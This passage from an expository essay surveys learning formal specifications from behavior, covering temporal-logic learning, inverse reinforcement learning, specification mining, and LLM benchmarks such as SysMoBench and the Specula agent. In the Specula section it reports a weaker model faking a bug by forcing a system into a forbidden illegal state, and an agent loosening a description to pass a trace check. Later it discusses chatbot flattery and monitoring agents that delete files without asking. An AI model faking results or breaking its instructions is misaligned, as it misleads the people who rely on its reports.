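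However, the labels have to be reliable. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) consider a learner that sees examples of valid text and examples of harmful text, and has to identify the text that is valid and not harmful. They prove that this can be impossible too. They attribute the difficulty to an incomplete supply of harmful examples, but in the case their proof constructs, every harmful string eventually appears. The harmful strings also appear among the valid examples, so a "valid" label gives no information about harm. The learner has a growing list of harmful examples and can't tell whether it will ever stop growing. This is Gold's problem with harmful examples in place of valid ones. A company that collects reports of harm, but no judgments that anything is harmless, would be in a similar position.

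A system may not need to identify a rule to follow it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any countable list of infinite candidate sets, a learner can, from some point on, produce only new, acceptable examples, even where it cannot identify the set. It may do so by drawing on an ever smaller part of what is allowed. This doesn't help a verifier, which needs the rule itself. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* finds that generation requires an infeasible number of examples even for regular languages. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that generation becomes at least as hard as identification if the learner must also avoid harmful strings.

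### Simplest, tightest, or from a short list

Learning programs have to return a formula, so they add a rule for choosing among those that fit the examples. A common rule is to choose the shortest. This is useless when all the examples show acceptable behavior, because the shortest formula that fits is "true", which allows every behavior. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed for this reason.

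Rejected examples make the preference for the shortest formula usable, but it can still select a wrong formula. Suppose the owner rejects "pickup, pickup, deliver". The shortest formula that accepts the three good shifts and rejects this one is X ¬pickup, which means that the second step is not a pickup. This formula places no condition on deliveries, and it allows the robot to collect a second object at the third step while still holding the first. More labelled shifts would eliminate it, but another short formula that fits the examples by coincidence could take its place.

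The usual defence of short formulas is that people can read them. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) gives this reason. It is a good reason if someone is going to check the result, but it isn't evidence that the rule people want is short. A formula's length also depends on the vocabulary. If the robot's log recorded "carrying" as well as the two events, "no pickup while carrying" would be a very short formula.

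Fahim and colleagues also deal with faulty recordings. If a sensor misses the first delivery in the second shift, the log reads "pickup, pause, pickup, deliver", and an acceptable shift appears to refute the one-at-a-time rule. Their method treats each recorded trace as a group of possible traces that differ from it in a limited number of entries, and requires the formula to fit at least one trace in each group. This helps prevent sensor errors from ruling out the correct rule, but it also allows more incorrect rules to fit the examples.

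The opposite preference is for the tightest formula, the one that accepts as little as possible beyond the examples. Unchecked, it returns the list of three shifts. Roy and colleagues therefore set a maximum size, and look for a formula within that size that accepts all the examples, such that no other formula of that size does so while accepting strictly less. There can be several such formulas, and the program returns one. It starts from "true" and keeps looking for something tighter, inventing negative examples as it goes to exclude formulas it has finished with. No person has judged those invented traces. (Scoring rules by how likely they make the demonstrations is a softer form of the same preference.)

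To test this, Roy and colleagues took 12 common LTL patterns, generated 10,000 acceptable traces from each and tried to learn the patterns back. Their better algorithm returned a formula at least as tight as the original in 5 of the 12 cases. In the other seven, it accepted something that the original forbids. Some of the five may also be wrong, since a formula tighter than the original is too strong. The algorithm used a shortcut to save time, so the results are better evidence about the difficulty of the search than about tightness as a principle.

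They also applied it to a simulated drone and learned, among other things, that a change in yaw angle always comes with a change in roll angle. This describes how the drone flew, but using it as a specification would forbid flat turns, a restriction nobody had asked for. The tightness preference assumes that behavior missing from the data is unacceptable, but sometimes it is missing only because the conditions that would produce it, such as bad weather, didn't occur.

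A third remedy is to fix a finite class of formulas in advance, for example all those up to a certain length. Roy and Huang prove that if the intended rule is in the class and their program compares all the remaining candidates, it finds a formula equivalent to that rule after a bounded number of labels. If the rule is not in the class, either no formula fits the labels, which reveals the problem, or a wrong formula fits all the labels so far.

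### How hard the search is

Even when the data are good enough, finding the shortest formula can take a very long time. In *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard*, Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2023) study the problem of deciding whether some formula of size at most k separates given acceptable traces from unacceptable ones. They leave out negation and "until" and consider every combination of the remaining operators. For a fixed set of events, the problem is NP-complete if formulas may combine "next" with "and", "next" with "or", "eventually" with "and", or "always" with "or", even with only two or three possible events. Otherwise it is easy. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) also reports hardness results for temporal logics.

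NP-hardness means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. It concerns the worst case. An easy way to see what it leaves open is the brute-force method that Mascle and colleagues describe, which tries all formulas in order of size. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number and length of the traces. The formula's size is the problem. With three possible events (pickup, deliver and pause), their bound on the number of formulas of size k is 32ᵏ:

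| Size of formula | Bound on the number of formulas |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 million |
| 7 | 34 billion |
| 10 | 1.1 million billion |

Programs can therefore find short rules, and practical ones do better than brute force by skipping redundant formulas or by handing the search to a SAT solver, a program that solves logical puzzles. Roy and Huang report that building the set of candidates for targets of size 7 took 8.8 seconds. For formulas made only from "next" and "and", Mascle and colleagues give a fast approximation algorithm whose answer is at most three times as long as the shortest. They also prove that no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the shortest unless P = NP. In their setting, it is not known whether the problem is NP-complete when "until" is added to the other operators.

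The problem is hard because the formula must be short. Without that limit, and with negation available, one can quickly write a formula that lists the acceptable traces and rejects all others, though it would be useless as a general rule. If P equaled NP, a computer could find X ¬pickup faster, but that formula would still be the wrong rule.

### Many rewards for one behavior

Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, uses examples of behavior to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. An AI system then learns to act so that it earns high rewards. Examples leave the reward function as ambiguous as they leave a formula. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behavior, since no other behavior would earn more.

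Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the robot's choices. But rewards that look very different can also make the same behavior best. Suppose the robot holds one object at a time, never stops working, and values a reward 90 percent as much for each step it is delayed.

| What the robot does | Plain reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks up | 0 | 1.8 |
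| Delivers | 1 | −1 |
| Pauses while loaded | 0 | −0.2 |
| Pauses while empty | 0 | 0 |

The altered reward penalizes the robot for each delivery, but every plan that starts with an empty robot earns the same total under the original and altered rewards. A robot that alternates pickups and deliveries forever earns about 4.74 under either, and one that picks up an object and never lets go earns 0. The totals match because the altered reward assigns a value of 2 to being loaded, then at each step adds 0.9 times the new state's value and subtracts the old state's. Over a whole run, these adjustments cancel out.

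The two tables can favor different behavior when the surroundings change. Suppose a colleague starts taking each object from the robot as soon as the robot picks it up, and neither table has an entry for this. The plain reward gives the robot nothing. The altered one gives it 1.8 per pickup, and the deduction for delivery never applies, so the robot has a reason to seek that colleague out.

Behavior in several environments can therefore reveal more than behavior in one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that behavior in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant if the agent chooses partly at random but favors better actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which rewards various kinds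 of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited quantity, and which uses of the reward this ambiguity affects. If people need only the robot's best plan, they can tolerate ambiguity that doesn't change that plan.

### Goals and mistakes

These results assume that the demonstrator acts well, or at least that the learner knows how they fall short. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. Suppose a human porter shows the robot the job and leaves one parcel in the lift every shift. The porter may want all the parcels delivered and be forgetful, or someone may collect that parcel from the lift.

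Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior: p(R) = π, where π is everything the person would do in every situation. They let the learner know π perfectly. Many pairs still produce it:

| Planner | Reward | The porter, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic, with lapses | Parcels delivered | Wants deliveries and sometimes forgets |
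| The realistic planner reversed | Parcels not delivered | Wants to prevent deliveries and gets it backwards |
| Always takes the best next action | 1 for whatever the porter does, 0 for anything else | Never makes a mistake |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Has no goals |

All four readings predict the same actions, so more observation cannot show which is correct. For any reward, one can define a planner that turns it into the porter's behavior. This is close to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

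A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue that it doesn't help:

1. Any pair that fits can be turned into π by a short program that applies the planner to the reward. So no pair is much simpler than π itself.
2. From π, short programs produce the odd pairs, such as the porter who never makes a mistake. These are therefore close to the simplest possible.
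3. Reversing both planner and reward takes hardly any extra code. So "wants deliveries" and "wants to prevent them" are about equally simple.
4. A realistic pair has to contain much more detail. It must specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

The first three steps are theorems, given a programming language in which these basic operations are short. The fourth is a conjecture, supported by the complexity of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. If the conjecture is false, simplicity might not favor the odd pairs over the realistic one, but it still would not distinguish the realistic pair from its reverse.

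In reply, many methods assume that people are roughly rational with random slips. This rules out the reversed porter, but the parcel in the lift would probably count as something the porter wants, because a slip that happens every time looks like a goal. Other methods build in particular biases, such as a preference for immediate rewards, and infer the goals and the strength of the bias together. A third approach treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this seems extremely hard in practice and assumes that human goals are roughly those of evolution.

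A learner could also ask the porter, and an answer such as "I forgot" is useful if the learner assumes that the porter is mostly honest. The learner needs some assumption about how the answers relate to the porter's goals, and people's accounts of their own values change even with the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning goals from behavior requires "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People often agree when judging each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, which makes the result less bleak than the paper's title suggests. Few people would dispute the assumption that people do not reliably do the opposite of what they want, and it rules out the reversed porter. Cases where people disagree about whether something was a mistake are harder, and the answer then depends on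 which assumption is used.

### Situations that never occurred

So far the examples have at least concerned the right events. Suppose now that the robot works outdoors and should stop for ambulances, but none came by during the recorded shifts. All of these rules fit the recordings perfectly:

- G(ambulance ⇒ X stop): when an ambulance appears, stop at the next step.
- G(ambulance ⇒ X ¬stop): when an ambulance appears, do not stop at the next step.
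- G ¬ambulance: no ambulance ever appears.

The first two hold trivially, and another thousand shifts without ambulances would not distinguish them. The usual preferences for simple or tight formulas also give poor answers. The simplest formula doesn't mention ambulances, and the tightest includes G ¬ambulance, so the first ambulance to arrive counts as a violation whatever the robot does. The recordings also don't constrain the reward for a situation that neither occurred nor affected anyone's plans.

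Gold's setting excludes this problem by assuming that every acceptable trace eventually appears. Statistical guarantees allow for it but give rare traces little weight. Roy and Huang's program can test its final rule on fresh traces to bound the chance that the rule misjudges a trace from the same source. If the rule makes no errors on about 3,000 fresh traces, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it misjudges at most one trace in a thousand. If one shift in 100,000 involves an ambulance, a rule that gets every ambulance wrong can easily meet that standard. The chance that the 3,000 test shifts include an ambulance is about 3 percent.

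If recorded traces are not enough, the learner can ask about invented ones, because a person can judge a shift that never happened. In Roy and Huang's framework, the learner may ask about any sequence of events, or only about those that a model of the environment permits. Restricting the questions to the model spares people impossible ones, but the learner then identifies the rule only relative to that environment. If the model contains no ambulances, the learner treats rules that differ only about ambulances as the same and discards one without asking. Even a learner that may ask about any sequence can't ask about ambulances unless somebody has put "ambulance" on the list of events. Nobody had thought of the event in the case of the spacecraft that lost its bearings in a cloud of debris.

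### Safety rules and full preferences

A safety rule only has to separate acceptable from unacceptable behavior, while a full account of someone's preferences has to rank everything. This narrower aim removes some of the ambiguity in rewards, because a rule has no scale to get wrong and two formulas that accept the same traces are interchangeable.

Gold's theorem applies in full, since "at most n trips" is a safety rule. A minimum distance is also a safety rule, and the candidates "at least 1 metre", "at least 1/2 metre", "at least 1/3 metre" and so on, together with "don't touch", form the same kind of endless chain. But an engineer seldom needs the exact limit. If the true limit is 50 centimetres and the closest acceptable approach on record is 52, a rule set at 52 is slightly too strict and will rarely cause problems.

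How much of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies depends on the data. If a program learns a speed limit by watching drivers who all speed, it can't tell their usual speed from the limit, and the narrower aim doesn't help. If people instead label traces as safe or unsafe, the learner still has to assume something about their judgment. The assumption that people can recognize what they are labeling is easy to accept for collisions but much less so for "harmful advice".

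The ambulance problem also applies in full, and it probably matters more for safety rules because many of them concern rare events. Preferring tight rules can be unsafe, even though it errs on the side of forbidding things. For example, "never cross a red light" would fit ordinary recordings of careful drivers, but a car that followed it strictly could sit at the light with an ambulance stuck behind it.

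## Experiments in mining specifications from programs

Programmers rarely write formal specifications, but they have written a great many programs, most of which work most of the time. Specification mining uses these programs or their traces to infer specifications automatically. The traces are unlabeled, and some contain bugs. Even if every trace were correct, Gold's theorem would rule out a miner that always finds the right rule, so each miner relies on some further assumption about the programs it learns from.

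### How a miner works

Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, mined rules for using software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that other programs call. Their running example is a network server. It has to create a socket (a connection point that the operating system identifies by a number), attach it to an address, listen, accept connections, read and write on each one, and close everything at the end. Their miner recovers this protocol in five steps:

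1. **Record.** While the program runs, a tracer logs every call to the library, with its inputs and its result.
2. **Link.** The miner connects calls that share a value. If one call creates socket 7 and a later call attaches socket 7 to an address, the later call depends on the earlier one. An expert has to tell the miner, once for each library, which values matter.
3. **Extract.** The user names a type of call, such as "accept". The miner cuts out each such call together with a limited number of linked calls, and replaces the particular numbers with names such as x and y. Scenarios about socket 7 and socket 12 then look the same.
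4. **Generalize.** A learning program builds a state machine from these scenarios. Each arrow in the machine is a call, with a weight for how often the scenarios use it. The learner merges states that tend to have the same continuations, so the machine also accepts sequences that never occurred, such as a longer run of reads and writes.
5. **Trim.** The miner removes the arrows that a run is unlikely to take, and a person inspects what is left.

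The miner decides which arrows to trim by calculating how likely a run is to use each one at least once. Trimming by raw counts could remove an arrow that every run has to pass through. For example, the arrow leading into a loop in the middle of the machine might have a count of 5, while the loop itself has a count of 10,000.

The example server has a bug. Under a certain condition, it stops in the middle of a connection and never closes the socket. If that condition is rare, the recorded runs will all be correct, and the miner will infer the rule that the socket must be closed. A verifier can then check this rule on every path through the program, including paths that no test has taken, and find the one that leaves the socket open.

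Daikon, a tool from Michael Ernst and colleagues, learns about the values of variables instead of the order of calls. It looks for invariants, which are conditions that always hold at one point in a program or in every state a system can reach. Daikon has a fixed list of forms an invariant can take, such as "x is never 0", "x is less than y" and "this list is in order". It generates candidate invariants by filling in each form with the program's variables in every possible way. It then records the variables' values when procedures start and finish, and drops a candidate as soon as a recorded value contradicts it.

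Some of the surviving candidates are coincidences, so Daikon estimates the chance that each would survive by luck. Suppose x takes values from −5 to 4 and has never been 0. If all ten values were equally likely, the chance of not seeing 0 in ten recordings would be about 35 percent, so its absence isn't much evidence of a rule. After 44 recordings the chance falls below 1 percent, and Daikon can report "x is never 0" with some confidence. The calculation assumes that the values vary at random, but a test suite may never include the inputs that make x equal to 0.

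Template miners apply Daikon's approach to the order of events. Perracotta, by Jinlin Yang and colleagues, looks for pairs of events that fit a few fixed patterns, such as strict alternation. Texada, by Caroline Lemieux and colleagues, accepts any LTL formula with blanks, such as G(x ⇒ F y), and tries the recorded events in the blanks. With 100 kinds of event, even this short formula gives 9,900 candidate rules. Both tools can accept a rule that the traces sometimes break. Texada counts the occasions on which the traces could have broken a rule. The rule's support is the number of those occasions on which they didn't break it, and its confidence is that number as a share of the total. The user sets a minimum for each.

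### A file that 95 of 100 traces close

Suppose a miner has 100 traces, each from a different program. Every program opens one file, and 95 close it. The rule G(open ⇒ F close) then has a support of 95 and a confidence of 95 percent.

The miner reports the rule if the minimum confidence is 90 percent, which makes the five exceptions suspect. It reports nothing if the minimum is 99 percent. A miner as strict as Daikon would also drop the rule at the first exception. Ammons and colleagues' state machine would have an arrow from "open" to "close" and a rarely used one from "open" to the end of the run, and trimming would probably remove the rare one.

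The miner cannot distinguish the five suspect traces from one another, though they may have different causes. One program might leak files, so a server running it for weeks would eventually be unable to open more. Another might pass the open file to a component that closes it later, outside the recording. A third might run for a tenth of a second and leave the operating system to close the file when it exits, which is untidy but harmless.

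The minimum for support excludes rules that rest on very few cases, such as a rule that has a confidence of 100 percent because two events occurred together in two traces out of two. But a pattern with high support isn't necessarily a requirement. If all 100 programs print their version number before opening the file, a rule requiring that order has perfect scores, even though the programs don't need to follow it.

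The way a miner counts can also change the result. If it counts each opening separately, one bad program can outweigh all the others. Suppose one of the five leaky programs opens 1,000 files in a loop and closes none. The rule then holds for 95 of 1,099 openings, and its confidence falls from 95 percent to about 9 percent.

Mined rules describe what programs do, including their bugs. If the numbers were reversed, so that 95 programs left the file open and five closed it, the miner would not report a rule that files must be closed. If its templates included "after opening a file, never close it", it would report that rule with 95 percent confidence and list the five correct programs as suspected violations.

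### Counting votes among programs

Miners can still find bugs if common behavior is usually right, because rare deviations are then suspicious. Ammons and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that a program in use has presumably passed some tests. *Specification Mining*, a web page about the same project, compares the learner's use of frequencies to taking a vote. The result is more reliable if programmers make their mistakes independently, which they don't if, for example, they copied the same faulty example from a manual.

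Ammons and colleagues tested their miner on programs for the X Window System, which handles graphics on Unix computers. They chose a rule about copy and paste that a manual gives in English. Under this rule, a program that claims the current selection must pass along the time of the event that prompted the claim, such as a mouse click. When they trained the miner on all the programs at once, it failed to find the rule because too many programs broke it.

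They then fed the miner 16 programs one at a time. An expert checked the rule mined from the first program, and the miner tested each new trace against the rule it had so far. Traces that passed joined the training set. When a trace failed, the expert decided whether the program or the rule was at fault.

| Result of testing the 15 later programs | Number |
|---|---|
| The trace fitted the rule | 4 |
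| The rule was still too strong, so the miner loosened it | 6 |
| The program broke the rule harmlessly | 3 |
| The program had a bug | 2 |

The final rule closely matched the manual. The three harmless cases were programs that used the selection for purposes other than copy and paste, an exception the manual should have mentioned. This is a good result for a prototype, but a person had to decide which examples the miner should learn from. Only two of its 11 alarms were bugs, and the expert could consult the English rule when judging them.

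### How often the alarms are real

In *How Good are the Specs?*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) tested existing specifications on a much larger scale. They ran the tests of 200 open-source Java projects, along with 2.1 million automatically generated tests, while a monitoring tool checked the running programs against 199 rules for using Java's standard library. Researchers had written 182 of the rules by hand from the library's documentation, and a miner had produced the other 17 from large traces. Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues later extended the paper with further counts in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*.

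| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations reported | 5,263 | 1,141 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| False alarms among those inspected | 82.81% | 97.89% |
| Rules that led to at least one bug | 11 | 3 |

The inspections and bug reports took about 1,200 hours. Legunsen and colleagues reported 95 bugs, and the projects' developers fixed or accepted 76 of them. Six were in TestNG, a widely used testing framework. In one case, TestNG didn't lock a list shared by several threads before looping through it, so another thread could have changed the list during the loop.

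In a typical harmless violation, a program never closes an output stream of a kind for which closing does nothing. Closing every stream is a good habit, and a miner will infer it as a rule from carefully written programs. But the rule is too strong as a specification, because a program that breaks it in this way still does everything its users want.

The comparison between the two columns is weaker than it looks, because all 17 mined rules came from one miner and another miner might have produced better rules. The hand-written rules also performed badly, so mining can't be the only problem. When Legunsen and colleagues repeated the experiment with hand-written rules on 18 larger and more actively maintained projects, about 86 percent of 742 violations were false alarms.

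Part of the explanation may be that bugs are rare in popular projects whose tests all pass. If a rule has even a few legitimate exceptions, these can outnumber the bugs. Most deviations from the rule are then harmless, even if the assumption behind specification mining holds and deviations are more likely than ordinary behavior to be bugs. Somebody has to decide which deviations matter, and Legunsen and colleagues left this to each project's developers.

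### Language models that describe existing systems

The older miners use only events and values. A language model can also use the code, the comments, the bug reports and general knowledge of how such systems are supposed to work. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models can write a formal description of a real system in TLA+, a specification language that engineers at Amazon and Microsoft use. A TLA+ description lists a system's variables and the steps that can change them.

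The benchmark contains eleven systems, ranging from 175 to 5,360 lines of code. Four are small parts of the Asterinas operating system, including a spinlock. A spinlock lets only one thread use a resource at a time, while the others keep checking until it is free. The other seven are distributed systems, in which several computers coordinate. Three use Raft, a well-known protocol by which servers agree on a shared log of operations.

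Each description goes through four phases of checking:

- **Syntax:** the description has to be valid TLA+.
- **Runtime:** TLC, a verifier that works by exploring the states a description allows, has to run it without errors.
- **Conformance:** the description has to allow what the real system did. In the current version of the benchmark, the researchers cut recordings of the system into single steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. They then check that the description permits each step.
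- **Invariants:** TLC checks the description against conditions written by experts, for example that two threads never hold the lock at once.

In the notation E, M ⊨ P, the language model has to write M, the description of the system, while experts supply P. Cheng and colleagues point out that such a description doesn't necessarily capture the requirements behind the design. A high score therefore shows that the language model can accurately describe what the system does, but not that it can identify what the system should do.

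In May 2026 the benchmark's team reported on a rerun with newer models in an article published by SIGOPS, a society of operating systems researchers. The leading models scored near 100 percent on syntax but averaged only about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on invariants. Scores on invariants varied widely, with the weakest model at 16 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 at 81 percent.

Many of the errors came from reciting a textbook. ZooKeeper, a service that helps other distributed systems coordinate, has its servers elect a leader by exchanging votes. Each server keeps a table with one entry per sender, and a new vote from a sender replaces the old one. Claude Sonnet's description instead put every vote into a growing set:

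recvVotes′ = recvVotes ∪ {newVote}

The prime marks the value after the step. Suppose server B votes for A and then switches to C. ZooKeeper's table now holds only B's vote for C, but the set in the description holds both votes. Any later step that counts votes can then reach a state that the real system never enters. The model probably got this from formal-methods textbooks, where collecting all votes as evidence is common.

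The same description also ruled out steps that ZooKeeper takes in every election. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later round than its own, it advances its round number and then processes the message. The description allowed a server to process a message only if the server's round number was already high enough, so a server that was behind could never catch up. Both mistakes are hard to notice by reading because the description is a plausible leader-election protocol, though not the one ZooKeeper uses.

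Conformance scores miss mistakes about the parts of a system that the recordings don't cover. *SysMoBench* (2026), a blog review of the benchmark, also asks whether the score penalizes good abstraction, since leaving out irrelevant detail is part of an engineer's skill.

The alternatives are worse, though. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026) tested four Claude models on the spinlock, and all four wrote JavaScript specifications that passed the syntax, runtime and invariant phases. Only conformance separated them, with scores from 21 to 89 percent. The lowest-scoring specification, from Claude Haiku 4.5, rejected every action, so it never left its first state. It satisfied the rule that two threads never hold the lock at once because no thread ever got the lock. It still scored 21 percent on conformance because 6 of the 28 recorded steps don't change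 anything.

In the same test, the description by Claude Fable 5, the most capable of the four models, failed on every release of the lock, partly because its format made the release step depend on an extra variable that the test didn't set. With a simpler format, all four models reached 100 percent on the spinlock. But when Dubray used the simpler format for a larger system, the version of Raft in the widely used database etcd, none of 20 first attempts passed every phase.

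### Specula

An agent that can test and revise its work does much better than a model that writes a description in one attempt. According to SIGOPS, Specula, an agent from largely the same team, reached full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's current tasks. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Specula* that the agent found 249 bugs, 207 of them new, in 48 open-source projects. A typical run took under four hours and cost about $57.

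Specula writes the invariants as well as the description, so it produces both P and M. It works in a loop:

1. A coding agent reads the project's code, comments, documents, bug reports and revision history, and writes invariants. It has to give evidence for each one.
2. It writes a TLA+ description of the parts of the system that affect those invariants.
3. It adds logging to the real system, records traces and checks that the description allows them.
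4. TLC searches the description for states that violate an invariant.
5. For each violation, the agent tries to make the real system do the same thing. If it can't, it goes back to correct the description or the invariant.

Steps 3 and 4 together prevent some cheating. An agent can pass the trace check by writing a description that allows almost anything, but such a description is more likely to fail when TLC checks it. This happened with the version of Raft in the Kudu database. To make a trace fit, the agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. TLC then found that a late message could delete an entry the servers had already agreed on, and the agent had to repair the description properly.

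The evidence that the agent cites shows where its invariants come from. Many invariants have more than one source.

| Evidence cited | Share of invariants |
|---|---|
| Code and comments | 87% |
| Bug reports, proposed changes and security advisories | 74% |
| Earlier fixes, revision history and tests | 43% |
| Documentation and published literature | 20% |

A bug report and its fix record that a person objected to something a program did and that a developer agreed. To that extent, Specula mines human judgments as well as behavior, which older miners couldn't do. This may be a large part of why its alarms are much more reliable than those in Legunsen and colleagues' study.

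Specula also filters the violations it finds. Just under half of those that reached step 5 were real bugs, and the agent dismissed about the same number because they came from errors in its description or its invariants. A person using an older miner would have had to sort these out by hand. The filtering depends on a strong model. Specula found 62 bugs in five of the projects with Claude Opus 4.8, but only 10 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. In six cases, the weaker model faked a bug by forcing the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbid.

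Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, because the agent reproduced every reported violation in the real code. This shows that the systems behave as reported, but whether that behavior is wrong depends on whether the invariant is correct. The best evidence that it is wrong comes from the developers, who have confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs that the team reported to them. The team had not reported the other 160 bugs.

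In many cases, there is little dispute about whether the code is wrong. Specula found a deadlock in libgomp, a library that helps programs compiled with GCC run in parallel. A thread could wake up, fail to detect that work was waiting and go back to sleep, leaving the whole program stuck. The library has two paths for waking such a thread, and only one of them marks the work as waiting. A vote between the two paths would be a tie, but a deadlock is clearly undesirable, and a developer confirmed the bug.

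MongoDB, a widely used database, is a less clear case. In Raft, once the servers report an entry as committed, a majority of them have it in durable storage, where it would survive a power cut. MongoDB can run in a faster mode that reports an entry as committed when a majority have it only in memory. Specula found this in the revision history and replaced the textbook rule with a weaker one:

| Rule | Formula for each server s |
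|---|---|
| Raft's rule, as in etcd | commitIndex[s] ≤ durable_storage[s] |
| The rule Specula mined for MongoDB | commitIndex[s] ≤ Len(log[s]) |

Here commitIndex[s] is the position of the last entry that the server reports as committed, and Len(log[s]) is the length of its log in memory. The weaker rule is right for finding places where MongoDB departs from its developers' design. But a customer who assumes that "committed" means "safe from a power cut" wants the stronger one, because a proof of the weaker rule would not show that their data is safe. Claude Sonnet went wrong with ZooKeeper by following the textbook instead of the code, but following the code here would give this customer the wrong rule.

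Specula also revised invariants after the system broke them, in 36 of the 48 projects. In SONiC, an operating system for network switches, it began with the rule that the two gateways of a link are never both on standby. The agent loosened the rule when TLC found a legitimate violation, such as a moment during a handover when both are on standby, and the fourth revision held. A careful engineer would do the same, but each revision moves the rule closer to what the system already does. To avoid excusing real bugs, Specula requires evidence that the old rule was wrong. That evidence comes from the project's own files, so a misunderstanding shared by all its developers could end up in the rule.

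Other projects have had similar success on a smaller scale. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* describes an agent that wrote specifications for pKVM, the part of Android that isolates virtual machines from one another, and found four substantial new bugs. In *An AI wrote its own TLA+ invariant* (2026), a tool received only traces of a small etcd program, with no properties to check. It wrote an invariant whose violation matched an open bug report filed after its language model's training cutoff. The model presumably used its general knowledge of such systems to decide what counts as a violation. For databases, that knowledge is probably a good guide to what people want.

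### Mining rules from an AI system

Mining would be easy to apply to a chatbot or an AI agent, since companies already record large numbers of conversations and actions, but it could turn a common fault into a specification. Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' mistaken claims in 95 of 100 conversations and corrects them in the other five. A miner would report agreement as the rule and the five corrections as suspicious. With more data and a better miner, the rule could perfectly describe when the chatbot flatters people, and a verifier could then prove that the chatbot meets it.

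The assumption that common behavior is right is also weaker here than it was for the X programs. Different people wrote those, so their mistakes were at least partly independent. A million conversations with one chatbot all come from the same network, so a fault introduced in training can appear in nearly all of them. Comparing chatbots from different companies would help a little, but if their training rewarded the same flattery, it would still be common behavior and would still be mistaken for correct behavior.

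Specula's success suggests that it helps to mine records of what people objected to, along with the behavior itself. For AI systems, such records could include user complaints, incident reports and companies' written policies. These records would probably be harder to use than a software project's bug reports. Nearly everyone who reports a deadlock wants it fixed, but one user may complain that a chatbot refused a request while another may complain that it agreed to a similar one. Neural networks also lack the comments and readable code that Specula cited for most of its invariants.

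A mined rule can still be useful as a description of normal behavior. Ammons and colleagues mention intrusion detection systems that learn how a program usually behaves and raise an alarm when it does something else. If an AI agent has asked for permission before deleting files in every recorded session, a monitor could stop the agent the first time it doesn't ask. The monitor only detects changes, so nobody has to decide whether the usual behavior is good, but it also won't stop an agent that has deleted files without asking from the start.

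## Experiments in fitting signal temporal logic to recorded signals

Engineers who work on cars and engines have plenty of recordings of speeds, pressures and distances, which they can use to choose the numbers in a signal temporal logic (STL) formula. The form of the rule is often obvious, such as that a car should stay below some speed, but the speed itself is hard to choose. Programs that fit such numbers rely on STL's robustness score.

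### How robustness works

Suppose a car's speed is 18, 24 and 27 metres per second (m/s) at three successive moments.

| Part of the rule | How to calculate robustness | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Distance to the threshold, negative on the wrong side | speed < 30 | 12, 6 and 3 at the three moments |
| "Always" | The minimum over time | G(speed < 30) | 3 |
| "Eventually" | The maximum over time | F(speed < 20), from values of 2, −4 and −7 | 2 |
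| "And" | The smaller of the two parts | Both of the last two rules | 2 |

The signal satisfies the rule if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. The size of the result indicates the margin for error. With a robustness of 3, every speed reading could be wrong by almost 3 m/s and the car would still have stayed below 30. Tumova and colleagues also mention temporal robustness, a separate measure of how well a signal tolerates delays.

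Robustness has no fixed unit, which causes trouble when a rule combines different quantities. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2013) uses the rule that a car never exceeds 120 miles per hour and its engine never exceeds 4,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). A car that peaks at 119 mph and 4,400 rpm has margins of 1 and 100, so its robustness is 1. One that peaks at 110 mph and 4,495 rpm has a robustness of 5, although its engine is almost at the limit.

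The score also measures only what the formula requires. The earlier rule requires the gap to the car ahead to return to at least 20 metres within 3 seconds whenever it falls below 20, but it doesn't limit how small the gap gets in the meantime. If the gap is 25, 17, 18 and then 22 metres at one-second intervals, and stays at 22, the robustness is 2. It is still 2 if the second and third readings are 1 metre.

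### Fitting a single threshold

Replacing the 30 with an unknown number p gives the rule G(speed ≤ p), which fits the three readings for every p from 27 upwards. A program that has only acceptable recordings usually picks the tightest value, 27, for which the robustness is 0, leaving no safety margin.

The learned rule, "always at most 27 m/s", can be too strict or too permissive. If the car later drives safely at 29 m/s, a monitor using the rule reports a violation. But if the legal limit on that road was 20 m/s, the driver was speeding at two of the three moments, and the rule permits those speeds. A verifier could prove that a self-driving car never exceeds 27 m/s, and the car could still break the law on every trip.

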